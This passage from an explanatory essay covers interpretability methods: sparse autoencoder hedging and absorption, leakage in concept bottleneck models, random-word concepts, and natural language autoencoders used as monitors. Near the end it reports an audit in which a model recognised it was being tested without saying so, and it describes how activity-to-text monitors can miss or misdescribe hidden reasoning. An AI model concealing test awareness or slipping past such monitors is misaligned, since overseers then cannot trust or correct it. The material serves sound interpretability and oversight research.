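In 2025 Chanin and colleagues described a different distortion, hedging, which occurs when the dictionary is too small for all the concepts. Imagine a dictionary with room for concept A but not for concept B, where B appears in 30% of the cases with A and never without it. If the feature represents A alone, its squared error is 1 whenever B is present, or 0.30 on average. If it also includes a fraction t of B, the average error is

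0.3 × (1 − t)² + 0.7 × t²

The error is lowest, at 0.21, when t = 0.3. The autoencoder therefore adds 30% of B to a feature that people will label "A". An engineer who strengthened the feature to get more of A would also get some of B.

Rewarding accurate reconstruction leads to hedging, while rewarding sparsity leads to absorption. A larger dictionary reduces hedging because it has room for more concepts, but it also has more of the specific features that cause absorption.

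Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give one theory relating the average number of active features (rate), the reconstruction error (distortion) and the degree to which features mix concepts (polysemanticity). They prove that reducing any one of these can't improve the best achievable values of the other two, and generally makes them worse.

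A dictionary with two features, only one of which may be active at a time, shows how sparsity can encourage features that mix concepts. Each feature is on or off, and concepts A and B are perpendicular directions of length 1. The dictionary could contain one feature for A and one for B, or one for A and one for the combination A + B.

| Concepts present | Probability | Squared error with A and B | Squared error with A + B and A |
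|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Only A | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The mixed dictionary has a third of the error of the separate features, so training would favour it. If two features could be active at once, the separate features would reproduce every case exactly and mixing would gain nothing. Mencattini and colleagues show that, for separate features like these, rate and distortion always add up to the average number of concepts present. That number is 0.8 here, with a rate of 0.5 and a distortion of 0.3 when one active feature is allowed, and a rate of 0.8 and no distortion when two are.

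The result also depends on how often the concepts occur together. If both occurred in only 2% of cases and each occurred alone in 24%, the error would be 0.02 for the separate dictionary and 0.24 for the mixed one.

The example, like some of their exact results, relies on simplified concepts that don't overlap. But the same choice arises in an autoencoder trained on real text whenever two themes, such as legal language and numbered clauses, usually appear together. A sparse dictionary may then have one active feature where there should be two, and a labeller will probably name it after the more noticeable theme.

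Label scores may not reveal the problem. Mencattini and colleagues worked out how any valid measure of mixing would have to change with rate and distortion, then checked existing measures on autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma, a family of open models from Google. No widely used measure clearly met this requirement. Scores based on labels written by a language model took the most computation and did worse than much simpler measures.

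### Choosing the names before training

Another approach is to fix the names first and train the network to fit them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues popularised this design in 2020 as the concept bottleneck model. The network predicts a list of named concepts from an image, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a final layer predicts the bird's species from those concepts alone:

image → concept scores → outcome

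People first have to annotate the training images for every concept. Engineers can then train the model in three ways:

- Independent training fits the final layer to the true annotations, separately from the part that predicts concepts.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then fits the final layer to its scores.
- Joint training fits both together by minimising the error on the outcome plus λ times the error on the concepts.

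In Koh and colleagues' tests on 200 bird species, joint training gave about 80% accuracy and independent training about 76%. Part of a gain like this can come from leakage, where a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't cover.

Leakage is possible because a score is a number between 0 and 1, whereas the concept is only a yes or no. Take a model that predicts from knee X-rays who will need surgery. One of its concepts is "narrowed joint space", but its list omits bone spurs. Half of the patients with a narrowed joint also have a spur, and among patients with a narrowed joint, exactly those with a spur will need surgery. Joint training could give a narrowing score of 0.9 to those with a spur and 0.8 to those without, and fit this final layer:

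surgery score = 10 × narrowing − 8

The result is 1 for patients with a spur and 0 for those without. Both concept scores round to "yes", so the concept predictor looks perfectly accurate for these patients. A doctor would see a formula with one familiar input, but its predictions for these patients depend entirely on whether they have a spur.

Leakage also interferes with an expert's ability to correct a concept before the model makes its prediction, which is a main attraction of these models. If a radiologist confirms the narrowing by setting it to 1, every patient with a narrowed joint gets a surgery score of 2. Although the radiologist is right about the joint, the correction erases the only useful information in the formula.

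A simple way to measure leakage is to replace the scores with yes-or-no values, refit the final layer and see how much accuracy falls. For patients with a narrowed joint, it would fall from 100% to 50%. In 2025, Enrico Parisini and colleagues proposed more general measures, based on information theory, which compare how much information the scores and the true annotations contain about the outcome. Among the patients with narrowing, the annotation is always "yes" and so contains no information about the outcome, while the score contains one bit, enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds.

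A concept score can also leak information about other concepts. Some overlap is legitimate, since birds with black wings often have black tails. To account for this, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2023 to compare how well each concept's score predicts the other concepts with how well its true label predicts them.

Training the concept predictor first and the final layer afterwards doesn't prevent leakage, as Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021. A score for "this digit is a 4" will tend to be slightly higher for a 9 than for a 0, because a handwritten 9 looks more like a 4. The final layer can use that difference even if the concept predictor was trained without the outcome.

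Passing only yes-or-no values to the final layer removes most of the room for leakage, but accuracy suffers if the list of concepts is incomplete. As a compromise, Marton Havasi and colleagues proposed a model in 2022 that predicts yes-or-no concepts one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, and has a separate channel for information that the concepts miss. The reader then at least knows that part of the prediction comes from information outside the named concepts. In 2025 Antonio Almudévar and colleagues instead added a training penalty for any information in a concept's representation beyond the concept itself. If the penalty worked perfectly in the knee example, the scores for patients with and without a spur would be the same, and the model would need "bone spur" on its list to predict surgery.

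### Random words as concepts

Annotating images is expensive, so many newer models use concepts from a language model instead. The language model lists attributes such as "long yellow beak", and a network trained on captioned pictures scores how well each phrase matches an image. In 2023 An Yan and colleagues tried random words in place of these attributes and found that, across eight data sets, a large set of random words predicted almost as well as a large set of sensible attributes.

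The mathematics explains how this can happen. Suppose the network turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, z, and each phrase's score is a weighted sum of them. With 512 phrases whose weights are independent of one another, the scores are s = Tz, where T is a square table of weights that has an inverse. For any linear formula w·z on the original numbers,

w·z = (wT⁻¹)·s

So a final layer on the scores can reproduce any linear classifier on the raw image features, whatever the phrases mean. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the names describe how the model tells the classes apart.

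A short formula is a safeguard. Five random words can't reproduce 512 numbers, so a model restricted to five concepts has to use relevant ones. In 2024, Divyansh Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing such models at a small, fixed number of concepts per class. Yan and colleagues found that 32 well-chosen attributes could distinguish 200 bird species almost as accurately as about 10,000 generated ones. But sparsity only reduces the problem, since the knee formula leaked with a single term.

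### Evidence in favour of the features

Despite their faults, features from a sparse autoencoder are usually easier to name than a language model's own neurons. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) measured how clearly the activity of a neuron or feature differs between categories of text, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, neurons in a Gemma model averaged 0.405, while features from an autoencoder with about 65,000 features averaged 0.680.

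Four parts of speech shared about 38% of their most active neurons, and a smaller autoencoder reduced this overlap only to about 18%. Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one concept from the model without disturbing others. One method, which weakens a feature most when its level of activity is typical of the unwanted concept, worked better on the autoencoder's features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Switching features off completely worked better on the autoencoder's features in only 19 of 40. A feature's strong and weak activity can belong to different concepts, as in the essay example, so a method that accounts for the level of activity can use a feature even when no single name describes it accurately.

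### From labels to whole descriptions

A newer method uses a language model, rather than a fixed dictionary, to describe each snapshot of a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One turns a snapshot into text, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the text alone. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction.

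When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not mentioned it in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to confirm their findings with independent methods, because nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify the activity. If the copy that writes descriptions always wrote "Paris" for activity about Rome and "Rome" for activity about Paris, the copy that reads them could learn the code and rebuild both perfectly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from Chalnev's early version of the method. Its descriptions were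 enough to pick out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better than the descriptions at sorting the same activity into categories.

Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that as training went on, descriptions of a model's activity became better at predicting its behaviour but included more details that the context didn't support. Chen proposes rewarding a description for how well it fits the whole range of activity it could refer to, instead of one reconstructed snapshot. In three families of models, this slowed the growth of unsupported details and preserved the gain in prediction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes training the monitored model itself, so that linear classifiers can read specified facts from its activity and researchers can check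 the answers against known values.

Anthropic already uses such descriptions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain a network's mechanisms completely, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to detect from their output. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A false description is more dangerous when it makes harmful activity sound innocent than when it raises an alarm, because investigators can test an alarm and lose only some time, but they have no reason to investigate activity that sounds innocent.
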